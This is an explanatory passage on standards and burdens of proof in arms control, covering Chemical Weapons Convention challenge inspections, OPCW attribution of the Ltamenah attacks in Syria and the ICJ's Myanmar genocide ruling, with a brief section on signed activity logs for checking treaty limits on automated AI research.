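# Standards of Proof in Arms Control Verdicts and What Signed AI Activity Logs Could Prove

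## How evidence becomes a formal verdict

Arms control treaties limit or ban weapons, and most depend on some way of checking that member states comply. The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) of 1968 forbids most of its members to acquire nuclear weapons, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects their nuclear material. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 has its own inspectorate, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), but the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has none. When one state suspects another of cheating, somebody has to assess evidence such as soil samples, satellite pictures or gaps in the paperwork and reach a compliance finding, a formal statement that the state has or has not kept its obligation.

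The evidence is often inconclusive. According to *Assessing Compliance with Arms Control Treaties* (2007), written by an international group of experts for the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, flagrant cheating is the exception and most disputes concern ambiguous activities. Some remain unresolved. In September 1979, a US satellite recorded a flash over the ocean south of Africa that might have been a banned atmospheric nuclear test. No effective detection system covered the region, and despite long scientific investigation there is still no agreed conclusion. In 1997, Cuba accused the United States of dropping crop pests on it from a plane. The members of the Biological Weapons Convention met formally to consider the charge but reached no definitive answer.

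### From facts to response

Every regime has four stages, in some form, for handling a suspected breach: collecting facts, assessing what they mean, deciding whether they amount to a breach, and choosing a response. A regime may not separate these stages cleanly.

In two Cold War disputes, states agreed about what had been observed but disagreed about whether it broke a treaty. Nobody doubted that the Soviet Union had built a large radar near Krasnoyarsk. States disagreed about its purpose, because a radar at that site was legal for tracking objects in space but not for missile defence. Moscow later admitted the breach and dismantled the radar. In the second dispute, radioactive gas from Soviet underground tests drifted across the border, and the parties disagreed about whether the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 forbade that. Better measurements would not have helped, because the English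 text used "debris" and the Russian text used "osadki", which has a slightly different meaning, and both texts had equal authority.

A different body can also decide at each stage. Under the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996, which has never entered into force, a worldwide network of stations collects signals and a technical organisation processes them, but the treaty leaves the final judgement to the member states. The GCSP experts noted that this treaty and the Chemical Weapons Convention both barred their technical bodies from drawing conclusions from the data. In 2018, however, the members of the chemical convention gave its secretariat the task of identifying who had used chemical weapons in Syria. Usually, inspectors report and a council or conference of states decides. The UN Security Council, where each of the five permanent members has a veto, may then decide on any punishment.

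Courts play almost no part in arms control verdicts. Dunworth (2019), in *Compliance and Enforcement in WMD-Related Treaties*, notes that no supreme international body has authority to punish non-compliance, and that states have rarely tried to bring weapons disputes before the International Court of Justice. As of 2007, according to the GCSP group, no arms control treaty let a party take an accused state before an independent tribunal for a binding judgment. Political bodies therefore give most of the verdicts, and they consider more than the evidence. Revill, Borrie and colleagues (2019), in *Compliance and Enforcement*, a study for the UN's disarmament research institute, write that such judgements depend on how grave the alleged breach is, the source and credibility of the allegation, the regime's investigative tools, and the wider politics, including the power of the accusing states.

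### Standards of proof, from weakest to strongest

A standard of proof is how strong the evidence must be before a body may state a conclusion. Lawyers use a rough scale of five standards.

1. Reasonable suspicion: specific facts, more than a hunch, that make it sensible to look further. According to Akin's *ICJ Renders Historic Judgment In The Myanmar Genocide Case* (2026), a law firm's analysis, a state must open an investigation once there are "reasonable grounds to suspect" genocide or a related offence.
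2. Reasonable grounds to believe: reliable evidence that would lead an ordinarily prudent person to the conclusion, even if other explanations remain possible. The Rome Statute, the founding treaty of the International Criminal Court, sets this condition for an arrest warrant. OPCW investigators have also worked to it in Syria.
3. Balance of probabilities: the claim is more likely true than false. Mr Justice Denning gave the classic wording, "more probable than not", in *Miller v Minister of Pensions*, an English case of 1947.
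4. Clear and convincing evidence: the claim is highly probable, well past a narrow lead, though some doubt may remain. In the *Graniero Claim* (1959), which arose from the peace treaty with Italy, a conciliation commission looked for "clear and convincing proof" that the claimant had suffered "treatment as enemy", where the evidence included generalities and a self-serving declaration.
5. Beyond reasonable doubt: no reasonable alternative explanation is left. The Rome Statute requires this for a conviction.

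The Rome Statute appears twice on the ladder because the same court applies a low standard to an arrest and the highest to a conviction. The standard rises with the consequences of the decision, since a court can release a suspect if the case weakens, but a guilty verdict is much harder to reverse.

The statute of the International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN's court for disputes between states, contains no such scale of standards. Bills's thesis on the court's practice finds that "sufficient" evidence is enough in many disputes, while grave allegations require "conclusive" or "fully conclusive" evidence. The court applied the strictest phrase, "fully conclusive", in Bosnia's genocide case against Serbia, decided in 2007, and scholars disagree about what it means. *Evidentiary issues in the ICJ's genocide judgment* argues that the court had for practical purposes adopted the criminal standard,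 beyond reasonable doubt. That reading fits poorly with the judgment, because the court's *Summary of the Judgment of 26 February 2007* (2007) describes a state's responsibility for genocide as "not of a criminal nature". *Consistency in the ICJ’s Approach to the Standard of Proof* (2022) sets out another reading, in which "fully conclusive" may be a variant wording of a standard the court already used. There is less dispute that the court has consistently asked for more proof when the charge is graver, and *Revisiting the Standard of Proof for Charges of Exceptional Gravity* (2023) criticises it for allowing little flexibility even where evidence of intent is very hard to obtain.

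Applying that test on 19 November 2026, the court found for the first time that a state had committed genocide. It ruled, by nine votes to six, that Myanmar had committed the crime against the Rohingya minority in 2017, as Mail & Guardian's *ICJ finds Myanmar committed genocide against Rohingya in historic ruling* (2026) reported. Aceris Law's *ICJ Finds Myanmar Responsible For Rohingya Genocide* (2026) describes three thresholds in the judgment: fully conclusive evidence for the charge of genocide, a high level of certainty for the failures to prevent and punish it, and only reasonable suspicion to trigger the duty to investigate.

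The case also shows how a court can use facts that others gathered to a lower standard. Much of the record came from a UN fact-finding mission that could investigate but not judge. Myanmar's counsel had argued that a UN label gives a report no weight in itself, as Adnan recounts in *From Fact-finding To Fact-proving At The ICJ*. The judges looked at the mission's methods and corroboration and treated its factual reports as generally reliable. They gave no weight to outsiders' legal conclusions and drew their own.

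The hardest element was intent, which the court had to infer from conduct. Under its test, intent to destroy the group had to be the "only reasonable inference" from the evidence. Myanmar offered counter-insurgency as an alternative explanation. Prospect's *Genocide, in all the circumstances* explains that this failed because fighting insurgents does not account for shooting people as they fled, or for replacing their villages with military bases and new settlers. Six judges dissented. In Akin's account, they thought the majority had not ruled out reasonable alternatives and had weakened the threshold by relying on accumulated context. Fifteen judges applied an established test to the same record and split, which suggests that naming a standard limits disagreement but does not eliminate it.

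Most arms control treaties name no standard of proof. The NPT does not contain the words "compliance" or "non-compliance". The chemical weapons and test-ban treaties use both words but do not specify how sure anyone must be. Intent also matters in arms control. Laboratory work with anthrax may be legal if its aim is a vaccine and illegal if its aim is a weapon. The GCSP group saw no objective measure for judging such purposes, particularly without an impartial body to do it.

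### Who loses when the evidence stays inconclusive

The burden of proof decides which side loses if the evidence falls short of the standard. Under the rule in Denning's pension case, a party with the burden wins if its claim is more probable than not and loses if the probabilities are equal. At the ICJ the accuser bears the burden, so The Gambia had to prove genocide in its case against Myanmar.

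Arms control sometimes reverses the burden of proof, because the suspected state owns the buildings, keeps the records and employs the witnesses, so an outsider can rarely prove what went on inside. The model agreement for nuclear inspections therefore lets the IAEA's governing board report a state to the Security Council when the agency is "not able to verify" that no nuclear material has been diverted from peaceful use. Nobody has to show that any material was diverted. Under such a rule, an unanswered question can support an adverse finding, which it could not do if the accuser carried the burden.

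A state that has no banned weapons may be unable to prove it. Before the 2003 war, the Security Council demanded that Iraq fully account for its weapons programmes, and gaps in the account counted against the country. UN inspectors gained extensive access in 2002 and found no weapons of mass destruction. Exhaustive searches after the invasion also found none.

In the Myanmar case, the ICJ allowed itself to draw inferences more freely where Myanmar controlled the evidence and would not cooperate, but it kept the burden of proof on The Gambia. It also found that Myanmar had breached a 2020 order to preserve evidence. Because this breach was separate, a state could be at fault for failing to preserve records, whatever they would have shown.

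Even with a burden of proof, a dispute gets a usable answer only if some body has the power to give one. The GCSP experts asked whether a treaty body could return a verdict of "innocent" as well as "guilty", and how an issue leaves the agenda when nobody decides it, but they had no settled answer.

### False accusations and missed violations

Setting a standard of proof means weighing the risk of accusing a state that kept its obligations against the risk of missing a violation. With the same evidence, a stricter standard leads to fewer false accusations but more missed violations.

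The threshold for accusing a state of a breach should depend on how harmful each possible error is. Let *p* be the probability, given all the evidence, that the state is in breach. Let *F* be the harm of a false accusation and *M* the harm of a missed violation. The expected harm is (1 − *p*) × *F* for accusing and *p* × *M* for staying silent, so accusing is the better choice when *p* is greater than *F* / (*F* + *M*). If both errors are equally bad, the threshold is one half, which is the balance of probabilities. If a false accusation is ten times worse, the threshold rises to 10/11, or about 91%. Two governments that agree on the probability can therefore reach different verdicts because they weigh the harms differently, for example when one worries more about a hidden weapon and the other about a war on a false pretext.

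The probability of guilt also depends on the starting probability of cheating, so evidence that looks damning on its own can still leave innocence more likely. Revill and colleagues note that significant, outright violations are rare. Suppose, for illustration, that one state in a hundred is cheating in a given way, and that inspectors find evidence that is 20 times as probable if a state is cheating as if it is not. This multiple is called the likelihood ratio. The evidence raises the odds of guilt from 1:99 to 20:99, a probability of about 17%. Reaching even odds would take a likelihood ratio of 99, and reaching 91% would take a ratio of 990.

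Both errors have happened. The 2003 accusation against Iraq was false, at least about the weapons that governments said it then held. Before the 1991 Gulf War, a real violation was missed when Iraq ran a nuclear weapons programme that stayed largely unknown while the IAEA was inspecting its declared material. The Soviet Union also kept up a biological weapons programme, in breach of the Biological Weapons Convention. When anthrax killed at least 64 people in Sverdlovsk in 1979, Moscow blamed infected meat, and President Yeltsin did not acknowledge a leak from a weapons plant until 1992.

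Only better evidence reduces both errors at once. In the 1970s and 1980s, US officials suspected that some Soviet underground tests exceeded an agreed limit of 150 kilotons. They interpreted the seismic signals using data from their own test site in Nevada, where the rock absorbs much more of the energy than the older, more stable rock at the Soviet site. This made the Soviet explosions look bigger than they were. European analysts thought the same signals were consistent with the limit. In 1988 the two countries set off one calibration explosion each and measured the yields on site, so both sides could reinterpret the seismic record.

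### Signed activity logs

If a state is one day accused of breaking an agreement to restrict automated AI research, its signed activity logs may raise the same questions about what verdict the evidence can support and who gives it. AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision, now do part of the work of developing new AI systems, and states might agree to limit this. One way to check compliance is a signed activity log, a running record of what the agents and computing jobs in a data centre did, including which program ran, on which machines, when, and with what commands and results. A cryptographic signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce, seals the entries. Anyone with the matching public key can detect later changes, but the signature cannot show that an entry was true when written or that no other machines were running unlogged.

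## Challenge inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention

In a challenge inspection, any member of the Chemical Weapons Convention can have international inspectors sent to any site in another member's territory, and the suspected state has no right to refuse them. Routine OPCW inspections cover sites that a state has declared, such as chemical plants, while challenge inspections can also cover undeclared sites. The rules are in the treaty's article on suspected breaches, *Article IX Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding*, and in Part X of its Verification Annex. No member is known to have requested a challenge inspection since the convention came into force in April 1997.

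### The request and the vote to stop it

The accusing state sends its request to the Executive Council, made up of 41 elected member states, and at the same time to the Director-General, who heads the OPCW's staff. Under Part X, in the OPCW's *Chemical Weapons Convention*, the request must contain at least:

- the name of the suspected state;
- the point of entry where the inspectors will arrive;
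- the size and type of the site;
- the suspected breach, the treaty provisions concerned, and "all appropriate information" behind the concern;
- the name of an observer, whom the suspected state may turn away, though the final report then records the refusal.

The accusing state also gives the site's coordinates, if possible to the nearest second, and draws a perimeter at least 10 metres outside any building. The Director-General acknowledges the request within one hour and checks that it is complete. The treaty requires only a "concern" about "possible non-compliance". States must refrain from unfounded requests, but nobody has to certify that the evidence is strong. The Director-General must then pass the request to the suspected state at least 12 hours before the inspectors are due to arrive.

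A challenge inspection goes ahead unless the Executive Council votes to stop it within 12 hours of receiving the request, whereas most international bodies need a majority before they can act. The Council can block the inspection only if it considers the request frivolous, abusive or clearly beyond the treaty's scope, and only with the votes of three quarters of all its members, or 31 of 41. Neither the accuser nor the accused may take part in the decision. If both sit on the Council, the inspection goes ahead if nine of the other 39 members abstain or vote against blocking it.

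### From arrival to final report

No national of either state may join the inspection team. If the accusation is that someone has already used chemical weapons, the team follows Part XI of the annex, which lets it visit hospitals and interview victims. At a suspected factory or store, these are the deadlines:

| Step | Latest time |
|---|---|
| The host starts recording vehicles that leave the site | 12 hours after the team reaches the point of entry |
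| The host accepts the requested perimeter or proposes another | 24 hours after the team reaches the point of entry |
| The host brings the team to the perimeter | 36 hours after the team reaches the point of entry (24 at a declared facility) |
| Any dispute over the perimeter ends, and the host's version stands | 72 hours after the team reaches the site |
| The host gives access inside the requested perimeter | 108 hours after the team reaches the point of entry |
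| The inspection ends | After 84 hours, unless the host agrees to more |
| The team submits a preliminary report | 72 hours after it returns to base |
| The host sees a draft of the final report | 20 days after the inspection ends |
| The team submits the final report | 30 days after the inspection ends |

A host that uses all its allotted time can keep inspectors out of an undeclared site for 108 hours, or four and a half days. It has 36 hours to bring the team to the site and 72 hours to negotiate the perimeter. The host's alternative perimeter must include the whole of the requested one, so the host can keep inspectors farther away for a while but cannot exclude any building within the requested perimeter.

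While they wait, the inspectors can work in a band 50 metres wide around the perimeter. They log and film the traffic leaving the site, check departing vehicles, and take samples of air, soil and waste water. But the host has at least 12 hours' notice and need not start recording exits until 12 hours after the team arrives, so at least 24 hours can pass without any record of what left. The inspectors also may not search people leaving the site or their private cars, and a sample vial or a hard disk would fit in a pocket or a car.

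### Managed access

Inside the perimeter, the host and the inspectors negotiate over what the team may see. Rules known as managed access let the host protect secrets unrelated to chemical weapons while still answering the inspectors' question. The host may remove sensitive papers, cover equipment, and log off computers. In exceptional cases, it may admit only individual inspectors to certain areas. It may also limit how many buildings the team enters, but the inspectors must be allowed to choose which ones. If one of twenty buildings contains a hidden weapons line and the team may enter five, it has a one-in-four chance of choosing that building.

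The host must still allow as much access as it can, taking account of its constitutional rules on property and searches. If it withholds something, it must make every reasonable effort to show by other means that nothing illegal is there. For example, it might lift part of a cover or let an inspector look into a room from the doorway. The treaty forbids the host from using these protections to hide a breach.

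The host may limit sample analysis to whether chemicals on the treaty's lists, or their breakdown products, are present. But Trapp (2019), in *Compliance Management Under the Chemical Weapons Convention*, points out that any toxic chemical intended as a weapon is a chemical weapon, listed or not. Chlorine, an ordinary industrial chemical, is not listed, so this limited analysis would miss a chlorine bomb factory.

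Practice runs suggest that challenge inspections can work at secret sites. *The Conduct of Challenge Inspections Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Tucker 2002), the record of an expert workshop, includes lessons from trials at British government facilities. The British organisers concluded that no building was too sensitive to allow some form of access, and that inspectors became suspicious when the host was too helpful. Seven other countries, among them the United States, India and Pakistan, had run trials by then, but all with teams of roughly ten, and a large military or industrial site could need many more people. A comparable right to inspect data centres would be harder to apply, because the convention's rules let a host switch off computers, and those computers would be what inspectors needed to examine.

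### Who judges the result

The inspectors report the facts they found but do not give a verdict. Their report also assesses how much access and cooperation they received and how far that let them do their job. The host may ask for changes to the draft to protect confidential information, but the OPCW's staff decide whether to make them. The final report goes to every member state, and the accuser and the accused each add their own assessment.

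The Council then considers whether a breach occurred, whether the request was within the treaty's scope, and whether the accuser abused the right to make it. Substantive decisions need two thirds of all members, or 28 votes, so 14 members can prevent a finding by withholding their support. The two states in dispute have a right to take part in the review. Article IX bars them only from the earlier vote on stopping the inspection.

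Because the convention sets no standard of proof, one Council member could vote for a finding on the balance of probabilities while another required near certainty, and both would be acting within the treaty. The burden of proof is also unclear. The host must make every reasonable effort to demonstrate its compliance, which places some of the burden on it, but the convention does not specify what the Council should conclude if the host fails. A report of poor cooperation could support a finding of breach or leave the case open.

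It is not settled whether the Council has the power to judge compliance. Trapp, a chemist who advised on the treaty negotiations and later worked at the OPCW, recalls that some negotiators wanted each state to judge for itself, while others expected the Council to do it. He infers that the Council has this power, because it decides by majority and must review every challenge inspection report.

If the Council sees a need for action, it can ask the state to put matters right by a deadline and recommend measures to the Conference, the assembly of all members. The Council brings particularly grave and urgent cases to the UN General Assembly and Security Council. If a request was abusive, the Council examines whether the accuser should pay any of the inspection's costs, which is the only penalty for abuse in Article IX. The article does not define abuse or explain how to tell it from an honest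 mistake.

### Why states have not used it

Tucker notes that nobody requested a challenge inspection in the convention's first five years, even though the United States repeatedly and publicly accused Iran of breaking the convention and Cuba publicly accused the United States of breaking it at Guantanamo Bay. According to Trapp, the mechanism was still unused when new reports of chemical attacks in Syria emerged in 2014. A later request would have been hard to hide, because the whole Council would have received it and every member would have received the inspectors' report.

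One likely reason is fear that an inspection will find nothing and the accused will claim innocence. According to the workshop record, inspectors were unlikely to find a "smoking gun" such as filled munitions, and a pattern of discrepancies was a more realistic result. A clean inspection may prove very little. Suppose a government thinks a site is equally likely to be a weapons plant or an innocent factory, and that inspectors would find proof at three out of ten real weapons plants. If they find nothing, the probability of a weapons plant falls only from 50% to about 41%. If they would find proof at nine out of ten, it falls to about 9%, and the accused state has a fair claim to be believed. In both cases, the public would hear that inspectors found nothing.

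A request can also expose intelligence sources, because the accused state receives it. In the workshop's fictional case, the evidence consists of infrared images of night work, an intercepted call between two plant managers, and a remark by a chemical worker to a visiting American doctor. Revealing the call would show the accused government that someone was listening to its phones, and describing the worker could endanger him. An accuser can leave out such details, but a request with few details is easier to portray as abuse.

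The workshop record also mentions fear of retaliation. A state that sends inspectors to a rival's military base may soon have to receive them at its own. Managed access reduces this burden but does not remove it.

Governments seldom publish their reasons for not doing something, so weighing the explanations takes judgement. Syria gives some evidence that fear of failure mattered more than fear for intelligence sources. In 2013 the Council told OPCW staff to inspect any further site that a member identified as part of Syria's chemical weapons programme, unless the Director-General thought it unwarranted or consultations settled the matter. The Council could not block such a visit, yet no member invoked this right either. Trapp thinks states found the formal procedures too politically risky and feared that a failed investigation would damage them. The OPCW instead set up missions with the Syrian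 government's agreement.

### Asking questions instead

Article IX also lets a state with doubts about another seek clarification without an inspection. It can ask the other state directly, and that state must answer within 10 days with enough information to resolve the doubt. It can also ask through the Council, which forwards the question within 24 hours and again expects an answer within 10 days. If the answer is inadequate, the Council may have a group of experts examine the available information, and the requesting state can ask for a special session of the Council. If the doubt remains after 60 days, the requesting state may ask for a special session of the whole Conference.

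In October 2021, 45 states used the direct procedure to question Russia about the 2020 poisoning of the opposition politician Alexei Navalny. Russia denied involvement and replied with questions of its own. The exchange did not resolve the dispute, and no state went on to request an inspection. Britain's Department for Energy Security and Net Zero still counted the poisoning among Russia's violations in its November 2026 *Statement to the 31st Session of the Conference of the States Parties*.

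A second accusation came in February 2026, when Britain told the OPCW that epibatidine, a frog toxin, had been used on Navalny, who died in prison in 2024. Russia's envoy replied that toxins fall under the biological weapons treaty and are outside the OPCW's remit, according to The Insider's *Россия направила в ОЗХО ноту, в которой отвергает обвинения в отравлении*. The objection is weak because the Chemical Weapons Convention defines chemical weapons broadly, but it moved the argument from the facts to the convention's scope.

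Russia has used the same procedure against other states. In July 2026 its envoy complained that Germany and others had not answered its questions about alleged chemical incidents in Ukraine, according to a strongly partisan Pravda.ru article, *Циничный саботаж Запада* (2026). Even if he was right, Article IX sets no specific penalty for failing to answer.

States can also ask the OPCW for technical help. After the 2018 nerve agent attack in Salisbury, Britain ran a criminal investigation and had the OPCW confirm the nerve agent's identity. Ukraine has relied on three OPCW assistance missions, which found riot control agents in samples Ukraine supplied, according to LB.ua's *Росія понад 125 тисячі разів застосовувала боєприпаси з хімічними речовинами* (2026). A laboratory can identify the chemical in a sample but not establish who used it.

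The dispute over Sudan shows how long the softer route can leave an accusation unresolved. In May 2025 the United States announced that Sudan's government had used chemical weapons in its civil war, which Sudan denies. In July 2026 US diplomats told the Council that Sudan must give inspectors immediate and unrestricted access, according to The National's *US demands immediate inspections of Sudan's chemical weapons and warns of consequences* (2026). The United States could have filed a challenge request instead. By September, several countries had formally asked for clarification, according to The National's *Chemical weapons experts demand Sudan 'chlorine attack' inquiry* (2026). In the same article Gareth Williams, a former senior OPCW official, said that leaked images appeared to show gas canisters adapted as munitions, which would be a breach even if nobody had used them. A challenge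 inspection could examine a workshop making such canisters.

In October the Council was still handling the matter under the clarification procedure, according to an EU statement quoted in Lebanon24's *ملف كيماوي السودان أصبح قضية قائمة*. The 60 days had passed by the time the Conference met in late November. Director-General Sabrina Dallafior told members that her staff had received no detailed information about the allegations and were waiting for the results of Sudan's own inquiry. She invited states to share evidence in confidence. At the same meeting, members approved a new group of African states for the Council, leaving out Sudan, The National's *Sudan shunned by anti-chemical weapons body amid scrutiny of army attacks* (2026) reported.

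In *OIAC* (2026), Sudan's state news agency SUNA presented Dallafior's remarks as a sign that the accusations lacked proof. An accused government can evidently claim exoneration without an inspection, which weakens one of the main arguments for avoiding inspections.

### Whether an unused right still deters

Defenders of challenge inspections reply that the right to request one can deter violations even if no one uses it. John Bolton, then a senior US arms control official, told the Conference on Disarmament in 2002 that the right was both a deterrent to would-be violators and a way to find facts. A government planning a secret plant has to allow for inspectors arriving at any time, and for having little more than a day to clear the site before they start watching the exits. But Tucker reports that some officials and analysts at the time feared the right would lose its credibility, and so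 its power to deter, if no one used it soon.

Non-use alone cannot show which of these views is right, because a plant that was never built leaves no evidence. Syria counts against the optimistic view, because the OPCW received reports of new chemical attacks there within about a year of Syria joining the convention. But deterrence may depend on the weapon. A nerve agent programme needs specialised equipment and ingredients that inspectors could recognise, while a government can hold chlorine for water treatment, so it has much less to fear from an inspection of its stocks.

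## Chemical attacks in Syria and the "reasonable grounds" standard

The OPCW blamed the government of Syria, a member state, for chemical attacks although no state had requested a challenge inspection. The Fact-Finding Mission investigated the attacks but could establish only whether someone had used a chemical weapon. The Joint Investigative Mechanism, and later the Investigation and Identification Team, investigated who was responsible.

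### From whether to who

The OPCW's Director-General set up the Fact-Finding Mission in 2014, after reports of chlorine attacks. The Mission used everyday words to express how certain it was about attacks at Ltamenah, a rebel-held town in Hama province. According to the *First Report by the OPCW Investigation and Identification Team* (OPCW, 2020), it found that sarin, a nerve agent, was "very likely" used there on 24 March 2017 and "more than likely" used on 30 March. Which phrase is stronger is unclear. The Mission's reports went to the OPCW's members and, through the UN Secretary-General, to the Security Council.

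The Security Council created the OPCW-UN Joint Investigative Mechanism in 2015 to name the people, groups or governments responsible for chemical attacks in Syria. The Mechanism graded its evidence as overwhelming, substantial, sufficient or insufficient, and would name a party only if the evidence was at least sufficient, meaning credible and reliable. It reported to the Security Council and kept the OPCW's Executive Council informed. It attributed four attacks to the Syrian government and two to Islamic State. For one of the four, the sarin attack at Khan Shaykhun in April 2017, its leaders said they were "confident" that the government was responsible, although "confident" was not one of the Mechanism's grades. Russia vetoed an extension, and the mandate lapsed in November 2017.

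No state has a veto in the OPCW's Conference, so supporters of attribution took the question there. On 27 June 2018, the Conference voted 82 to 24 to have the OPCW's staff identify the perpetrators of attacks in Syria that the Mission had confirmed or thought likely but the Mechanism had not attributed. The Investigation and Identification Team, created as a result, started work in June 2019 with 33 eligible incidents. It chose nine, partly based on the number of casualties and the quality of the available information, and began with three at Ltamenah. Its reports go to the Executive Council and the UN Secretary-General. The OPCW must also share its information with a UN body that collects evidence for criminal trials.

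### How strong "reasonable grounds" was

The Team committed to naming a perpetrator only if it had reasonable grounds to believe that the party was involved, the standard that UN commissions of inquiry generally use. It saw no conflict between this standard and the convention, which already requires OPCW staff to inform the Council of mere "doubts, ambiguities or uncertainties" about compliance.

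The report can be read as applying a more or less demanding standard. In a footnote, the Team called its standard akin to "reasonable suspicion", which lawyers often treat as lower than reasonable grounds. Elsewhere it wrote that it had found no other plausible explanation for the information as a whole, which comes close to the ICJ's strict test for genocidal intent. Governments can therefore quote whichever passage suits their view of the findings. Formally, the Team claimed only reasonable grounds. It also said it had no power to assign criminal guilt or make a final finding of non-compliance, and left those decisions to courts and the member states.

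### The evidence from Ltamenah

Syria did not recognise the Team and refused its coordinator a visa, so the investigators never visited the sites. They interviewed 20 people, received help from the authorities of 16 member states, and commissioned work from laboratories and forensic institutes. They attributed all three attacks to the Syrian air force.

| Date in 2017 | Aircraft and base | Weapon | People affected (at least) |
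|---|---|---|---|
| 24 March, about 6:00 | Su-22 plane, Shayrat | M4000 bomb containing sarin | 16 |
| 25 March, about 15:00 | Helicopter, Hama | Chlorine cylinder, through a hospital roof | 30 |
| 30 March, about 6:00 | Su-22 plane, Shayrat | M4000 bomb containing sarin | 60 |

The best evidence for the two sarin attacks was chemical. The M4000 is a Syrian-made bomb with two compartments. A paddle inside it mixes a chemical called DF with isopropanol and hexamine to make sarin before the crew loads the bomb onto the plane. The way a country makes its DF leaves traces in the finished sarin, and the OPCW had samples of Syria's DF from the stockpile Syria declared in 2013. A laboratory made sarin from two of those samples, and the resulting chemicals correlated strongly with those from Ltamenah. The Team knew of no other state or group that made sarin in this way. Outside scientists cannot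 check the full analysis, because it is in a classified annex that the OPCW shares only with member states.

Evidence about the aircraft came from witnesses, flight data and an early-warning network that people in opposition areas used to track planes. On 30 March, sources recorded an Su-22 leaving Shayrat air base at 5:36 and returning by 6:03. The base is about 95 kilometres from Ltamenah, so if those times are right, the bomb must have fallen several minutes before six. This is compatible with the witness accounts, which gave only approximate times.

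The evidence for the chlorine attack was weaker. The Team could not retrieve the cylinder. A medical expert who reviewed the records could not conclude with high confidence that chlorine had caused the symptoms, and the Team conceded that no single chemical proves the use of chlorine gas. But it had witnesses who saw a helicopter drop the cylinder, and no opposition force was flying aircraft in the area. The hole in the roof was at least 50 centimetres wide, enough for a cylinder about 38 centimetres wide, and the soil contained more chloride close to the cylinders than 50 or 150 metres away.

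The Team nevertheless used the same phrase for all three attacks. The phrase shows that the evidence for each attack met the threshold, but not by how much. The Mechanism's graded terms could have shown the difference. The standard still kept the Team from drawing some conclusions. The Team had information linking a particular Syrian unit, the Tiger Forces, to the chlorine attack, but too little corroboration to name the unit as responsible. It also could not establish who had given the orders.

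### Eleven months outside OPCW hands

A chain of custody is a record of who held a piece of evidence between its collection and its analysis. The most important metal fragment from the attack of 24 March 2017, part of a bomb's nose, reached the OPCW on 19 February 2018, almost eleven months later. The Team reconstructed the fragment's custody during those months from videos that a forensic institute had matched to the location, from OPCW paperwork, and from interviews with witnesses to the collection and transfer. It set aside a second fragment because its origin was uncertain and the Team could not fully confirm its custody.

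Once the OPCW had a sample, staff gave it a code and a numbered seal and sent portions to two laboratories, along with control samples to expose errors. But a seal applied in 2018 cannot show what someone did to a fragment in 2017. The Team answered that independent investigators can rarely reach a battlefield before one of the warring parties does. It therefore relied on agreement between the samples, the videos and the testimony.

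Two filling plugs from the 30 March bomb partly overcame this problem. Both were still closed, and specialists had considerable difficulty opening them. The chemicals inside matched the Syrian sarin process, and a forger would have had great trouble putting them there.

### Could someone have staged the attacks?

Syria's government said that armed groups fabricated chemical attacks to turn the world against it. The Team therefore tested the explanation of an air attack against several alternatives, including a weapon launched from the ground and a conventional strike with chemicals added later.

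The Team considered whether an armed group had stolen Syrian bombs or sarin. It found no sign of a theft, and Syria insisted that its stockpile had always been under its full control. The Team also considered whether fighters had collected contaminated fragments from an old weapons-testing range and planted them at Ltamenah. Groups close to Islamic State had come near one such range, but the Team could not confirm that they ever captured it. It also learned that Syria had tested the M4000 bomb there with mustard agent, not sarin.

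The Team also argued from motive. Plotters who had stored poisoned fragments for years and timed their use to match real flights would presumably have publicised the result, but hardly anyone heard of the 24 March attack, and the Mission first came across it while investigating Khan Shaykhun. This argument is plausible but weaker than the chemical evidence, because plotters can be incompetent.

The Team gave great weight to agreement between many sources, which is the strongest evidence when the sources are independent. Suppose that five pieces of evidence are each three times more likely under a government attack than under a staged scene. If the pieces are independent, their ratios multiply to a combined likelihood ratio of 243. If all five came from one group that had agreed on a story, the ratio might be little more than three. At Ltamenah, many of the witnesses, samples and flight warnings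 came from opposition territory, but the comparison samples of DF came from the Syrian government's own stockpile. To produce a chemical match with those samples, anyone staging the scene would have needed Syrian-type sarin as well as coordinated false testimony.

The Team decided to draw no inference from Syria's refusal to cooperate, so it kept the burden of proof on itself. The IAEA, by contrast, may report a state merely because it cannot verify that no nuclear material is missing.

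### From the report to the suspension

The Team's April 2020 report was the OPCW staff's first formal accusation that a member had used chemical weapons, according to The Trench's *Syria stands formally accused of violating the Chemical Weapons Convention*. The UN Secretary-General forwarded it to the Security Council, as the United Nations' *Letter dated 15 April 2020 from the Secretary-General* (2020) records. In July the OPCW's Executive Council adopted a list of measures for Syria to complete.

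Syria did not complete them, and on 21 April 2021 the Conference suspended some of its rights, including its vote in the Conference and the Council. France had proposed the motion on behalf of 46 countries, according to the Oman Observer. The vote was 87 to 15, with 34 abstentions, Asharq Al-Awsat reported. The motion needed two thirds of the members present and voting. Abstentions do not count, so it passed with 85% of the votes. The 87 states in favour made up 45% of the OPCW's 193 members.

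The Conference thus imposed a penalty based on findings made only to the "reasonable grounds" standard. That standard is easier to defend for a suspension, which members can reverse, than for an irreversible punishment. States carried out the harshest responses to chemical attacks in Syria without waiting for any finding. The United States struck Shayrat airbase on 7 April 2017, three days after the Khan Shaykhun attack and more than six months before the Mechanism attributed it.

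### Did the Team exceed the treaty?

According to a letter circulated by the United Nations (2020), Western countries had imposed the Team on the OPCW, contrary to the convention and its principle of consensus. The Team answered that the convention lets the Conference decide on any matter within the treaty's scope and requires the staff to carry out the tasks the Conference delegates to them. The rules for investigating alleged use also require inspectors to report any information that might help identify a weapon's origin.

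The consensus argument is weak, because the convention allows a vote when consensus fails. The more serious objection is that states had negotiated a detailed procedure for suspected breaches, which did not include a standing team to name culprits. The Team tried to stay within the treaty by reporting facts and leaving compliance to the member states. The distinction between facts and compliance matters when an activity's legality depends on its purpose, as with the Soviet radar at Krasnoyarsk. It matters much less here, because the convention bans any use of chemical weapons, even in retaliation. Once the Team had named the Syrian air force as responsible, member states could reject its findings or decide on a response, but they had almost no legal question left to settle.

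### The dispute over Douma

On 7 April 2018, 43 people died in an apartment building in Douma, a town near Damascus. The United States, Britain and France bombed Syria a week later. The OPCW's Fact-Finding Mission visited Douma, and in March 2019 it reported reasonable grounds to believe that someone had used a toxic chemical, probably chlorine, as a weapon. Two OPCW inspectors who had worked on the case, Brendan Whelan and Ian Henderson, objected that the investigation had left out contrary evidence.

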